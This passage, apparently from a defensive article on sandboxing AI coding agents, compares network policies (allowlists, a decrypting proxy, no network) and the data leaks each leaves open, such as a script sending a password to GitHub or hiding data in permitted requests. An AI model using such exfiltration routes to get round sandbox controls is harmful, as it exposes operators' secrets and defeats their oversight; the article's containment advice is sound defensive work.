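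| Allowlist without decryption | Install packages from listed registries and use Git with GitHub | Uploads to strangers' accounts at listed services, and data that those services pass on |
| Decrypting proxy with an allowlist | The same, with programs that accept the proxy's certificate | Data hidden in permitted requests, and data that approved services pass on |
| No network | Analyse files and run tests with software already installed | Data in printed output or in files that the harness collects |

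The leakage in the last row also remains under the other three policies, because the harness collects the code's output in every case.

Unrestricted network access is reasonable only if the sandbox contains nothing the operator would mind exposing, as during setup, before it receives any secrets. Even then, Tuttle points out, the code could attack other systems on the internet.

An allowlist greatly improves security for little effort. It blocks a script that tries to send a password to an unlisted server, and the attempt is a useful warning, since code that sorts a log doesn't need to contact an unknown address. But an attacker who knows that most coding agents can reach GitHub can have the script send the password there instead.

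The decrypting proxy is the only one of the four that lets the code work with GitHub while checking which account and repository the code uses. It also takes the most work to run, because the shop has to install certificates, write rules for each service and protect the proxy, which can read all the decrypted traffic. A shop that already has a broker for its GitHub token has done much of this work.

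For this agent, closing the network after setup is probably the best choice. The harness can pass logs and query results to the code as files, then collect the finished change, search it for secrets and upload it. Tests can use a database inside the sandbox. The shop should still leave the cloud role off the machine, because closing the network may not block access to the metadata service.

This wouldn't suit an agent that has to explore. If the fault turned out to be in a payment company's service, the code might need to call that service to reproduce the error. The shop could then allow access to one address for that stage, using a test account at the payment company, and block it again before the agent continues.
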